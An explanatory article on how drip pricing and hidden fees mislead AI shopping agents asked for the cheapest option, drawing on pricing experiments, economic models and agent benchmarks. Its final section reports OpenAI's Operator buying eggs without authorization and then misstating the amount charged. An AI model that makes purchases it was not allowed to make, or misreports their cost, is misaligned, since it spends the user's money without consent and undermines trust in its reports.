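# Drip pricing and hidden fees when AI agents are told to find the cheapest option

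## What happens when an agent is told to find the cheapest option?

Drip pricing is the practice of advertising a low first price and revealing further charges later in the purchase. Hotels do it with resort fees and ticket sellers with service fees. It now affects AI agents as well as human shoppers, because people ask agents to find or buy "the cheapest" flight, room, ticket or grocery order. An agent that takes this literally picks the offer with the lowest advertised price. That offer may cost more than one the agent passed over once fees are added, or it may lack something the user needed, such as room for a suitcase or the right to cancel.

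### From request to payment

A shopping agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with tools that let it act on shops' websites. It searches for and compares offers, and some agents also make the payment.

Some agents work through an ordinary web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an early example that received screenshots of a page and responded with clicks, scrolling and typing, so a shop did not have to build anything special for it. OpenAI has since retired Operator. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes its current counterpart, a browser on a remote computer that ChatGPT can keep operating after the user has closed the conversation.

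Other agents call functions that the shop's own software provides. Shopify, whose software runs online stores, opened its checkout to such agents on September 28, 2026. An agent in the shopper's browser can now read the checkout's contents, enter a discount code, change the address or shipping method, and submit the order once the shopper consents, according to News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026). Previously, an agent could only search a store and fill a cart.

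A purchase goes through much the same stages on either route. The user types a request, and the agent turns it into searches, gathers a list of offers and ranks them. It then opens the top offer, fills in names, dates and addresses, and reaches a checkout, where someone must approve the payment unless it was approved in advance. A reporter tried this in 2025 for *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, published by AARP, a US organization for older people. The reporter gave Operator a grocery list, a budget, the features wanted in a laptop and the conditions for a family flight. After several minutes on each task, the agent was ready to buy. It found that the supermarket was out of the right ice cream and asked whether it could substitute another product for one brand of plant-based hot dogs. The reporter stopped there and never provided a card, which was sensible because the same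 agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs a few months earlier.

Drip pricing causes errors when an agent ranks offers, because search results often show only the initial price. The remaining charges appear at checkout, after the agent has set the other offers aside. Unless it goes back and takes those offers to checkout too, a late fee raises what the user pays without changing which offer the agent chooses.

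### One ticket and its prices

An invented concert ticket is enough to separate the prices that people run together when they talk about what something costs.

| Line on the receipt | Amount | Part of the total price? | Part of the full cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, as listed | $60 | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory service fee | $14 | Yes | Yes |
| Tax | $5 | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Optional insurance | $8 | No | Only if the buyer needs it |

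The $60 is the base price, which the seller displays or advertises first. The $14 is a mandatory fee, which every buyer of this ticket must pay. Together they make $74, which can be the total price, the figure that a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule requires the seller to display. The seller may leave the optional insurance out of the total price. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get In, Decide, Prove* that the seller may also leave out government charges and shipping. The full cost is everything the user will pay to get what they need, which here is $79 for somebody who does not want insurance. If the seller adds the insurance by default and nobody removes it, the bill comes to $87.

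The base price and the total price are the same for every buyer, but the full cost also depends on what the buyer needs. Someone who needs the insurance has a full cost of $87 for the same seat, so the seller cannot print one full cost that is right for everyone.

Now suppose two other sellers have equivalent seats, with the same $5 tax and no service fee. Seller B lists the ticket at $68. Seller C lists it at $66 but delivers only by courier, which costs $10.

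| Seller | Base price | Total price | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the receipt above) | $60 | $74 | $79 |
| B | $68 | $68 | $73 |
| C | $66 | $66 | $81 |

If all three sellers display base prices, an agent that takes "cheapest" to mean the lowest displayed price chooses seller A, and the user pays $79. An agent that ranks by total price chooses seller C, and the user pays $81. Only ranking by full cost finds seller B, where the user pays $73. The example is contrived to make ranking by total price fail. Where most of what sellers hold back is mandatory fees, the total price should rank offers better than the base price does. But it can still differ from the user's own bill, which is what they asked about.

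Sometimes an agent cannot work out the full cost. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested whether merchants' websites give an agent enough information to decide on a purchase. They describe a resort whose rate page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge, but did not mention tax. They call a term determinate when the seller's published pages settle it for a given request, and the full cost at that resort was not determinate. An agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether the stay was within budget.

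### Four traps behind a low price

Mandatory fees distort the comparison in the same way for every buyer, so an agent can correct for them without knowing anything about the user. It needs prices that already include the fees, which it can get from sellers that display the total price or by taking each serious candidate as far as the checkout before ranking them. Disclosure rules can do more about this trap than about the others because a regulator can require sellers to show one total price that applies to all buyers.

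A cabin bag fee is a need-dependent charge, which only buyers who need something extra pay. An airline that charges for cabin bags may be the cheapest for a traveler with a small backpack and the most expensive for one with a suitcase, so an agent can read every price correctly and still recommend the airline to the wrong person. The agent can't find out what the user will carry by checking prices more carefully, so either the user has to say or the agent has to ask.

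The agent may have chosen the right offer and still pay too much because of the $8 insurance on the receipt. An added extra is an optional item or service that the seller places in the order by default or without a request. Researchers and regulators use the term "dark pattern" for an interface design that steers users into choices against their own interest, and "sneaking" for dark patterns that hide costs, delay their disclosure or add items without clear consent. Late mandatory fees can also count as sneaking, but an agent can remove only optional extras such as insurance. It helps to instruct the agent to check the order line by line just before payment and remove anything the user did not ask for.

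Restrictive refund terms add no charge to the receipt, so they are easy to miss in a search for the lowest price. A non-refundable room can have the lowest full cost on the day of booking but become the expensive choice a week later, when the traveler's plans change and the money is lost. Calculating the price more accurately doesn't solve this, so the agent has to treat the right to a refund as a condition that an offer meets or fails. For this reason, De Valois-Franklin and colleagues score clarity and suitability separately. A merchant that plainly states "no refunds" passes their test for clear terms, even though the offer doesn't suit a buyer who requires a refund.

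The refund terms bind the user even if only the agent has read them. In *Using Shop with personal AI agents*, its documentation for connecting an agent to the Shop app, Shopify warns that an agent that makes a purchase also agrees to the store's refund, return and cancellation policies on the user's behalf. It advises users to rule out unacceptable policies beforehand, for example by telling the agent not to buy from stores that refuse returns.

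### What "cheapest" leaves unsaid

A traveler who asks a friend to find the cheapest flight can leave out a lot, because the friend knows that the traveler always needs more than one small bag and that the meeting they are flying to may be rescheduled. An agent may know neither, and it cannot work out from the word "cheapest" which charges count, what the traveler will carry or how likely the plans are to change.

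De Valois-Franklin and colleagues give a sample request that fills these gaps. One adult wants a round-trip flight on fixed dates with a single carry-on bag. The trip may cost at most $200 "in total", and a cancellation within 24 hours must bring a full refund. The words "in total" make taxes and fees count toward the budget. Specifying the bag lets the agent include a charge that depends on the traveler's needs, and the refund requirement excludes offers that a price ranking would have favored. The request contains nothing about optional extras, so an agent could accept $8 of insurance without breaking its instructions if the total did not exceed $200.

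A request to find the cheapest option is a mandate, meaning the recorded authority that a user gives an agent, with its task, limits and conditions. Payment companies have begun to build such records into their systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographically signed mandates for the user's intent and for the cart. Signing a vague request does not make it more specific. The signature is good evidence of what the user authorized, but it does not show that the cart matched what the user asked for, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues note.

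The AARP reporter's flight request was fairly detailed. It named the airports, allowed only direct flights, avoided conflicts with the children's school calendars and excluded budget airlines. Excluding budget airlines probably removed some of the fares with the most separate charges. But none of the conditions the reporter mentions covered bags or refunds, and a family can easily spend more on bags than it saves on the fare.

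### What agents can buy in late 2026

In most current products, the agent does the shopping and the user authorizes the purchase. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which comes with most paid plans, can look for flights, compare products and prepare a booking. OpenAI designed it to request approval in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, and to offer the user control of the browser when it gets stuck. Google said in July 2026 that its Gemini Spark can research flight options and start the booking process (quoted in Thurrott, 2026).

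Agents now handle more of the payment. Operator asked the user to take over the browser and type in the card details. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its "dots" agents pay with a card the user adds once. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the business sees the real one. For now, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with eligible cards can use it. OpenAI expects that users will later set limits on spending, categories or time periods and leave the purchases to the agent.

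Google says its agentic checkout, which works at select US merchants, buys only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed; if the price has gone up, the purchase fails and the user isn't charged. This protects the user from fees added after confirmation. The feature doesn't support promo codes or loyalty rewards, so a shopper who has either may find a lower price by checking out without the agent.

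The Shop app goes further by letting users allow the agent to pay without approval for each purchase, within a weekly, monthly or total budget. By default, the agent only prepares the checkout and the user pays. Shopify holds the user responsible for purchases the agent makes under this setting and warns that disputing them might fail. A monthly budget of $300 would not stop an agent from buying seller A's ticket at $79, or at $87 with the insurance.

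Requiring the user to approve each purchase is a stronger safeguard, because the user sees what the chosen offer costs and can object to a surcharge or to insurance they didn't want. But unless the agent also reports the full cost of the offers it rejected, a user who approves $79 for seller A's ticket can't tell that seller B would have charged $73.

Some sellers do not let AI agents buy from them. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United announced its ban on November 11, 2026, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules. Constantin adds that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform. Other websites block automated browsers altogether. An agent that cannot open a seller's pages may have no price from that seller to compare, so it may find only the cheapest offer among the sites it can open.

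## Why do sellers reveal fees late, and how do human buyers respond?

Sellers reveal fees late because it usually raises their revenue. People who see a low price first are more likely to buy, and many keep the offer they picked even after they see the fees. Competition does not reliably end the practice, since a seller who advertises the full price may win few customers. Whether AI agents will end it depends on which charges they catch and how many buyers use them.

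### What StubHub gained by showing its fee late

The best measurement comes from StubHub, a US website for reselling concert and sports tickets. In 2015 it charged buyers a mandatory fee of 15% of the ticket price, plus shipping and handling on some tickets. Its listings had included these charges since January 2014. From August 19 to 31, 2015, StubHub left them out of the listings for a random half of its US visitors. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the results.

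Both groups chose from the same tickets at the same final prices. If a ticket cost $115 with the fee, one group saw $115 while browsing. The other group saw $100 and learned about the $15 fee only on the order review page, after picking the ticket. Several million people visited during the test. StubHub's software failed to randomize two sets of users properly, so Blake and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, which removed about a third of the sample. Including them did not change the main results.

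Visitors who saw the fee late spent 20.64% more on average, counting those who bought nothing. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least one ticket, and those who did buy spent 5.42% more than buyers in the other group. They bought slightly fewer seats each, but chose more expensive ones, more often in the first four rows. Hiding a percentage fee makes the price difference between seats look smaller than it is. With a 15% fee, moving from a $100 seat to a $200 seat costs another $115, but a buyer who sees only base prices sees a difference of $100.

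The higher spending per buyer accounts for about 28% of the gain in revenue, which Blake and colleagues consider a minimum. The low first price drew in people who would otherwise have bought nothing, and they probably chose cheaper seats, which lowered average spending. People who would have bought anyway therefore probably upgraded by more than 5.42%.

StubHub's click records help explain the gain. Of the visitors who saw only base prices, 28% clicked on a ticket, compared with 24% of those who saw full prices. At checkout, however, 19% of the base-price group went on to pay, compared with 33% of the full-price group. Many people left when the fee appeared, but enough extra people had reached checkout that StubHub still sold more. Fewer than a quarter of the base-price group went back to look for a cheaper seat. Those who did had to work out the fee for each new ticket themselves or take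 that ticket to checkout too.

Experience with the site reduced the effect of late fees only a little. Late fees raised spending by 15% among people who had visited at least ten times before, compared with about 22% among new visitors. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because frequent visitors may differ from new ones in other ways, such as income. StubHub moved the whole site to late fees on September 1, and over the next three months, buyers who had already seen the late fee spent as much as buyers who were new to it, so seeing it before seems not to have protected them.

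The experiment shows that people spent more than they would have if they had seen the full price upfront. The 21% doesn't measure how much they overpaid, because part of the extra money bought better seats and some of the additional buyers may have been glad they went.

It also fits earlier evidence from smaller settings. In 2012, when StubHub normally revealed fees late, it tested showing full prices from the start for a random 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those matches than to the other 66, though that estimate is rough because the test covered so few matches (p = 0.076). Blake and colleagues also cite work on eBay, where buyers responded more to the list price than to shipping costs.

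Drip pricing did not raise sales at a German cinema chain. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, whose study Blake and colleagues discuss, followed more than 34,000 of its online customers, some of whom saw a surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. Those customers were more likely to start a purchase but also more likely to drop out when the full price appeared, and the two effects cancelled out. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues argue that drip pricing has a limited effect online because customers can leave a checkout with almost no effort. Leaving was just as easy at StubHub, where sales rose, so ease of leaving can't be the whole explanation.

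StubHub's fee was the same percentage on every ticket, so apart from shipping, it didn't change how the tickets ranked by price. An agent told to buy the cheapest ticket on the site would have picked much the same ticket whether or not it saw the fee. It could still have gone over budget, or chosen StubHub when another website with a lower fee was cheaper overall.

### Why buyers keep the offer they picked first

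When sellers charge different amounts for extras, late charges can change which offer is cheapest. *Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing* (Santana, Dallas and Morwitz, 2020) examines this situation in six studies. In each, one seller had the lower base price but could become more expensive once a buyer added the usual extras. Some participants saw the prices of the extras from the start, while others saw them only after making an initial choice. In four of the studies, the decision had real consequences for participants or gave them a reason to choose as they really would.

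Participants who learned about the extras late were more likely to start with the seller that had the lower base price, which was the only price they had. Even after they saw the total and could start over, they tended to finish with the offer that cost more, and they were relatively dissatisfied with it. An agent that ranks offers by base price and never reconsiders makes the same purchase.

Santana and colleagues found evidence for three reasons why people did not switch:

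- **Perceived search costs.** Participants thought that starting over would take more effort than it was worth.
- **Self-justification.** Having made a choice, people want to believe it was a sensible one, and switching means admitting that it wasn't.
- **A belief that all sellers charge similar fees.** Someone who assumes that the other seller will add the same charges sees nothing to gain from going back. In these studies the assumption was wrong.

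The mistaken belief about fees is probably the easiest for a shopping agent to correct, because the agent can also take the other offer to checkout and compare the totals. A person can do the same, but has to fill in the forms again. That effort may also explain some of what happened at StubHub, where even people who should have expected the fee spent more when the site showed it late.

Experiments disagree on whether late fees increase buying. Santana and colleagues describe work by Robbert and Roth that compared drip pricing with showing the base price and the mandatory surcharges separately but at the same time. People who saw the surcharges late were less willing to buy and felt more deceived, though they underestimated the total by less. Huck and Wallace made a similar comparison and found that people who saw surcharges late searched less, bought more and made worse decisions, even after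 gaining experience. Neither result contradicts StubHub's, because StubHub compared late fees with a single all-inclusive price, and a separate surcharge is easy to underestimate even when buyers see it from the start.

### Why competition need not remove hidden charges

US hotels collected about $2.7 billion in fees and surcharges in 2017, according to industry data that Santana and colleagues cite. Yet if late charges leave customers dissatisfied, a hotel that advertises its full price should attract business. Gabaix and Laibson offer an influential explanation for why sellers still hide fees in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). They show that competing sellers may all keep a charge hidden even when advertising it would cost them nothing.

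Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. When guests book, they do not think about extras such as parking, phone calls and room service, but each later spends $20 on them. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the extras cost the hotel nothing. Because Hilton expects to earn this $20 from each guest, competition pushes its advertised room price down to $80.

A rival chain called Transparent then offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns travelers about Hilton's charges. A traveler who hears the warning could pay $100 at Transparent, or book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a cell phone and taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking. If avoiding the extras causes $10 worth of inconvenience, Hilton costs the traveler $90 and is still the better deal. Transparent's campaign saves Hilton's guests money and reduces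 Hilton's income but brings Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching buyers about a hidden charge makes them less profitable for every seller, including the one that taught them.

The general version divides buyers into attentive ones, who consider the extras when choosing a seller, and inattentive ones, who do not. Let α be the share of inattentive buyers, P the most a seller can charge for the extras, and *e* the money or effort a buyer must spend to avoid them. Sellers can't charge more than P because buyers will complain or leave if a charge is too high, and because the law restricts some charges.

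A seller that hides the charge sets it at P. Attentive buyers expect this and avoid the extras, so only inattentive buyers pay, and the seller earns αP per customer on average. A seller that publishes the charge has to keep it at *e* or below, since informed buyers would otherwise avoid it. At that price everybody buys the extras, so the seller earns *e* per customer. Hiding therefore pays when

αP > *e*.

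Exploiting inattentive buyers pays when their share times the price of the extras exceeds the cost of avoiding them. Gabaix and Laibson write this condition as α > *e*/P in their first proposition. In the hotel example, *e*/P is $10/$20, so hiding the price of the extras pays if more than half of the guests are inattentive. The table shows one case above this threshold and one below it, assuming that competition leaves hotels no profit.

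| If hotels hide a $20 charge | 80% of guests inattentive | 40% of guests inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Average income from extras, per guest | $16 | $8 |
| Room price that covers the $100 cost | $84 | $92 |
| Inattentive guest pays | $104 | $112 |
| Attentive guest's cost, with $10 of inconvenience | $94 | $102 |
| Price at a hotel with free extras | $100 | $100 |

When 80% of guests are inattentive, attentive guests prefer the hotel with the hidden charge because the other guests subsidize their room. Inattentive guests also choose it because they compare $84 with $100 without considering the hidden charge. When only 40% are inattentive, the subsidy is too small and attentive guests would do better at the open hotel. Competition then leads hotels in the model to publish a $10 charge and sell the room for $90.

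Under this condition, a market can always settle into a state where sellers hide their fees and no seller can gain by disclosing alone. Sellers may instead settle into publishing their fees if advertising reaches enough inattentive buyers.

There is some outside evidence for two of the model's assumptions. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although the ink can cost ten times as much as the machine. *Drip Pricing When Consumers Have Limited Foresight*, by Seim, Vitorino and Muir, finds a similar pattern at driving schools in Portugal, where learners who fail a test pay for a repeat course. The basic course is cheaper where schools face more competition, but the repeat course is not. At least 25% of the students surveyed had not paid attention to the repeat fees, either because they underestimated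 their chance of failing or because they did not know what another test would cost.

Buyers can also learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer extra fees the longer they have had an account, as the model predicts. They expect sellers to hide any particular charge less as people find out about it. But new buyers keep arriving, people forget, and sellers invent charges that buyers don't yet look for.

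#### Mandatory fees fit the model less well

The curse of debiasing depends on buyers being able to avoid the extra charges. An informed guest prefers Hilton only because the guest can take the cheap room and skip the extras. Buyers can, with some trouble, avoid paying for parking, cabin bags and optional insurance, but they can't avoid a mandatory resort fee. If Hilton charges $80 for the room and adds a mandatory $20 at checkout, an informed guest pays $100, the same as at Transparent, and no other guest subsidizes the room.

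Gabaix and Laibson note that hidden mandatory fees also survive in the model as long as some buyers remain inattentive. This is because a hotel that moves a $20 fee into its room price looks more expensive to people who compare initial prices, while informed guests gain nothing by switching to it.

Hidden fees can do harm that this version leaves out, because Gabaix and Laibson assume for simplicity that everyone books a room somewhere and that competing hotels end up charging the same amounts. Under those assumptions, every guest pays $100 whether or not hotels hide the fee. In practice, a hidden fee can draw in people who would have stayed home at the full price, as seems to have happened at StubHub. When hotels charge different amounts, late fees can also change which one looks cheapest, as they did with the three ticket sellers.

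### What if buyers expect hidden charges?

The argument so far assumes that some buyers don't think about later charges. If every buyer did, hiding a charge would backfire. Suppose several hotels refuse to publish their parking prices. A careful buyer assumes the worst about all of them, so the hotel with the cheapest parking gains by publishing its price. The next cheapest then has the same reason to publish, and so on, until buyers can infer that a hotel that still hasn't published its price is the most expensive.

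Economists who assume rational buyers therefore need another reason why late charges stay high, usually that finding prices takes effort. In Glenn Ellison's 2005 model, as Gabaix and Laibson summarize it, buyers know that extras exist but must spend time to learn their prices. Expensive extras then let a seller charge high-demand customers more than low-demand ones. Ellison recognized that these markups would not last if buyers could easily learn the prices, and suggested adding buyers who would never have bought the product had they foreseen its full cost. Gabaix and Laibson built on a related suggestion from the same paper.

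Even rational buyers can lose from hidden prices. *Search and Competition with Flexible Investigations* (2021) models buyers who decide how closely to examine a product, and compares a market with visible prices to one where the price appears late. Buyers do better with visible prices, whether they face one seller or several. When they see a price increase too late to react, they cannot punish the seller for it. They also know that if they examine a product and love it, the seller may charge a price that exploits their enthusiasm. They may therefore examine products less than sellers would like, which makes it less clear that sellers benefit from hiding prices.

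Blake and colleagues found signs that StubHub buyers both overlooked the fee and found it an effort to account for. The large number of people who left at checkout suggests that the fee surprised them. But frequent visitors, who should have known about it, also spent more, which is consistent with it being an effort to calculate the final price of one ticket after another.

An AI agent that can check twenty final prices in a few minutes should remove much of the profit from hidden fees if those fees are profitable because comparing final prices takes effort. If they are profitable because buyers overlook them, the result depends on how many buyers use an agent, and those who shop without one may go on paying as before.

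### The defense of separate charges

Separate baggage charges benefit travelers without a suitcase, who would help pay for other people's luggage if every fare included a bag. Santana and colleagues accept that charging separately for options can be a legitimate way to serve customers with different needs. Attentive buyers may benefit even more, because in Gabaix and Laibson's model inattentive buyers also subsidize the base price that attentive buyers pay.

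Airlines have also argued that late charges are neither deceptive nor harmful, since customers see the total before they pay and can still leave. Hook (2025) makes a similar legal argument in the *Journal of Corporation Law*. A customer at checkout may resent delivery, service and convenience fees of 10–15% but accept them and move on, and Hook considers this sort of drip pricing an annoyance rather than a harm the law should recognize.

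The later behavior of StubHub's customers gives Hook's view some support. Buyers who had been shown the fee late were 3.3% less likely than other buyers to abandon the site over the next year. Blake and colleagues treat that figure with caution, because a purchase also teaches people that a site is reliable, and they found no significant difference among users who had logged in before the experiment. Staying with a site also doesn't prove that a customer was happy to pay. Few customers would know what they would have spent if the fee had been visible from the start.

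The argument about suitcases supports charging separately for bags, but not revealing the charge late. An airline can list a bag fee next to the fare and still charge it only to travelers who need the service. In Santana and colleagues' studies, the extras were optional and priced separately for all participants, and only the timing of the price disclosure varied. Participants who learned the prices late made worse choices. The argument is even weaker for mandatory fees, because buyers can't save money by declining the service.

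### Could a shopping assistant make late fees unprofitable?

In October 2025, Boston University posted a working paper on an experiment that tested this with real purchases. The 1,608 participants received $15 each to buy gift cards in an online marketplace. The researchers varied the first and final prices of the cards across 33 levels. They also gave randomly chosen participants an automated assistant that flagged and linked to an identical gift card when one was available at a lower price.

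Drip pricing raised the average price people paid for identical gift cards. As the researchers varied the prices, the increase levelled off at about 10%, with a maximum of 13%. A seller therefore cannot keep earning more by moving more of the price to the end, presumably because larger fees send more people to other offers. These figures measure buyers' losses more cleanly than StubHub's 21% does, because concertgoers who spend more may get better seats, whereas the gift cards were identical.

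With the assistant, 63% fewer buyers overpaid. It also reduced the amount they overpaid so much that transparent pricing replaced drip pricing as the seller's most profitable strategy.

Participants who encountered drip pricing also rated the marketplace as less trustworthy, even though an independent seller had set the fees. The assistant reduced trust somewhat further, perhaps because it drew attention to the drip pricing. To protect its reputation, a marketplace could require sellers to show full prices, but it could also keep assistants out.

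The researchers built their assistant to find and flag a cheaper identical item, so the experiment shows how people and profits respond once that item has been flagged. It does not show that a language model would notice a late fee unaided. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports tests of computer-using agents in which one model bought a drip-priced product in 35 of 60 attempts when a better choice was available. If an agent overlooks late fees as human buyers do, hiding them remains as profitable as before, or becomes more profitable if users trust the agent and stop checking.

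Gift cards are also unusually easy to compare. Two cards for the same shop and amount are the same product, so the cheaper one is the right choice for everyone. Hotel rooms and air fares are rarely identical, so an assistant comparing them also has to know what the user needs.

Gabaix and Laibson's condition suggests that agents could either remove or restore the incentive to hide charges that buyers can avoid. If agents cut the share of inattentive guests in the hotel example from 80% to 30%, hidden extras would earn an average of $6 per guest. That is less than the $10 it costs to avoid them, so hiding should stop. But a good agent will also make extras easier to avoid, by finding street parking or unticking the insurance. If that lowers the cost of avoiding them to $2, hiding becomes profitable again, because $6 is more than $2. People with agents would then get cheap rooms, and the 30%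 without them would keep paying $20 for extras. This outcome is less likely with mandatory fees, because a seller gains nothing from a low first price when buyers' agents compare prices with the fee included. Wide use of such agents should therefore reduce the profit from hiding mandatory fees.

Sellers can also try to block AI agents. Van Loo (2026), in *Consumer Agents*, argues that the technology for a shopping assistant that finds and buys the best deals has long existed, and that businesses have used lawsuits and technical barriers to impede it. Amazon's exclusion of outside agents is a recent example. In the gift card experiment, the assistant could see every offer it needed, and the seller could not block it.

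## How can a correct search for the lowest price choose the wrong offer?

An agent that reads and sorts the listed prices correctly can still pick the wrong offer. Whether it does depends on how much fees differ between sellers and how far the agent looks before choosing.

### When the lowest base price loses

Let p be the base price of an offer and f everything the user must pay on top of it to get what they need. The full cost is p + f, and the user wants the offer with the lowest sum. An agent that takes "cheapest" literally looks for the lowest p instead. Suppose it prefers offer A to offer B because A has the lower base price. A is the wrong choice if

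p(A) + f(A) > p(B) + f(B),

which is the same as

f(A) − f(B) > p(B) − p(A).

So A wrongly beats B when A's base price is lower by less than A's fees exceed B's.

A traveler needs a room for three nights. Hotel A advertises $129 a night and adds a mandatory resort fee of $45 a night. Hotel B, which is just as good, advertises $159 a night and has no fee.

| Three nights, before tax | Hotel A | Hotel B |
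|---|---|---|
| Room at the base price | $387 | $477 |
| Resort fees | $135 | $0 |
| Room and fees | $522 | $477 |

Hotel A is $90 cheaper in the search results but costs $45 more on the bill. A 12% tax on everything would increase that extra cost to about $50.

Fees mislead the agent only when they differ between sellers. If hotel B also charged a $45 resort fee, A really would be $90 cheaper. Because B charges none, A becomes the wrong choice once its fee exceeds $30 a night, the gap between the two room rates. Since A has the lower base price, the traveler can't lose more than the $135 by which A's fees exceed B's. Sorting by base price therefore works well when sellers charge similar fees, but badly when only some sellers include everything in the advertised price.

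### Where the error enters

The simplest way to make this mistake is to sort by base price, and some tests of shopping agents reward it. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) uses four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers from real websites. In some tasks, an agent has to find the cheapest offer for a product, such as a particular phone. The correct answer is the matching offer with the lowest listed price, so an agent could get full marks on these tasks without checking delivery charges.

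Even this literal search often fails. In the current version of the paper, the best setup used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and let it keep notes as it moved between shops. It completed 63% of the cheapest-offer tasks, compared with all of the tasks that involved only adding specified products to a cart or going through a checkout. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which probably search better.

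Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, compared eight shopping benchmarks, including their own. They report that only theirs fully checks the user's budget against the final amount payable, after coupons and delivery fees. Three others do so partly, and four, including WebMall, don't. When they tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning, orders met the budget in 54% to 87% of tasks. Some budgets were target ranges, so a few of the failures may have been orders that cost too little.

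An agent may also stop after the first few results. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks by Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, includes a task to find the highest-rated home audio product within a price range, which one agent answered without opening all the pages it needed. Another agent, told to find the cheapest men's leather shoes with good reviews, used up its permitted steps by returning to the same products. Neither task involves fees, but an agent that stops early in a list sorted by base price sees only the offers with the lowest base prices, which may include the ones with the largest fees.

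Sellers can also quote prices on different bases. If an agent mistakes hotel A's $45 fee for a single charge per stay, it calculates a total of $432, and A again appears cheaper, this time by $45. An agent can make the same kind of mistake when there is no hidden fee. A guesthouse that charges $85 per person looks far cheaper than hotel B at $159, but it costs two people $170 a night. A hotel listed at $170 including tax looks more expensive than B, but B costs $178 with a 12% tax.

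*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment on this problem by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Eight language models chose between coffees sold in different package sizes. They had to request each piece of information separately, so the researchers could see what each model looked up. The researchers asked for the lowest price per weight in some runs and used vaguer wording in others. In some runs, each request also cost a simulated $10.

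| Share of sessions in which models chose the lowest unit price | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and each lookup cost $10, the models often didn't look up the package weight, so they could compare only package prices. The $10 fee is artificial, and skipping the lookup to save a little on coffee may be sensible, but checking offers also takes real agents time and money. A WebMall task took GPT-5.4 an average of about 25 steps, two minutes and $0.40 when it worked from the text structure of the pages without notes. A specific goal seems to protect against skipped checks, since most models given one kept looking up what they needed even at $10 per lookup.

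### Why checking the winner at checkout is not enough

Suppose the agent goes to checkout before reporting back and finds hotel A's resort fee. It now has the right price for A, but that alone doesn't show whether another hotel is cheaper.

| Hotel | Base price per night | Resort fee per night | Three nights with fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $129 | $45 | $522 |
| C | $135 | $40 | $525 |
| D | $142 | $35 | $531 |
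| B | $159 | None | $477 |

An agent that keeps only the three hotels with the lowest base prices keeps A, C and D. If it takes only A to checkout, it learns that the stay costs $522 but has no other final price to compare. If it takes all three to checkout, A is still the cheapest. The agent can then truthfully report that it compared final prices, but the traveler pays $45 more than at hotel B, which the agent excluded before making that comparison.

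Unless a hotel gives a discount, its full cost can't be below its base price, so the agent doesn't have to check every hotel. Once it knows that Hotel A costs $174 a night in full, it can ignore hotels that advertise $174 or more, but any hotel that advertises less, such as Hotel B, could still be cheaper. After checking B, the agent needs to check only hotels that advertise less than $159. This shortcut can fail when there are coupons or member rates, because they can bring the final price below the advertised one.

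The agent should therefore return to the offers it set aside when the price rises at checkout. Human buyers often don't go back, and an agent may not either if its instructions treat the search as finished. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a user can instruct an agent with a fixed budget to stop when it can't establish an upper limit for the total. This keeps the agent within budget but doesn't make it compare the offers again. With a budget of $500, the agent wouldn't book hotel A, but with a budget of $550 it could.

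### The $31 eggs

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes a February 2025 test of Operator, OpenAI's early browser agent. Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave Operator an address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered".

Operator needed to log in to grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the payment cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato but noticed the site's $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, another delivery service. Fowler walked away from the computer and learned a few minutes later, from a credit card app alert, that Operator had bought a dozen eggs.

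| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| One dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Charged to the card | $31.43 |

After the purchase, Operator reported a total of $19.68. Fowler suspected that Instacart's checkout screen had obscured some of the fees. No combination of the charges in the table adds up to $19.68 with the eggs, so overlooked charges alone can't explain the agent's figure.

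Fowler had not authorized the purchase. He had asked Operator only to find eggs, and OpenAI had said at Operator's launch that the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* classifies the case as an unauthorized purchase that followed a request for a price comparison. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

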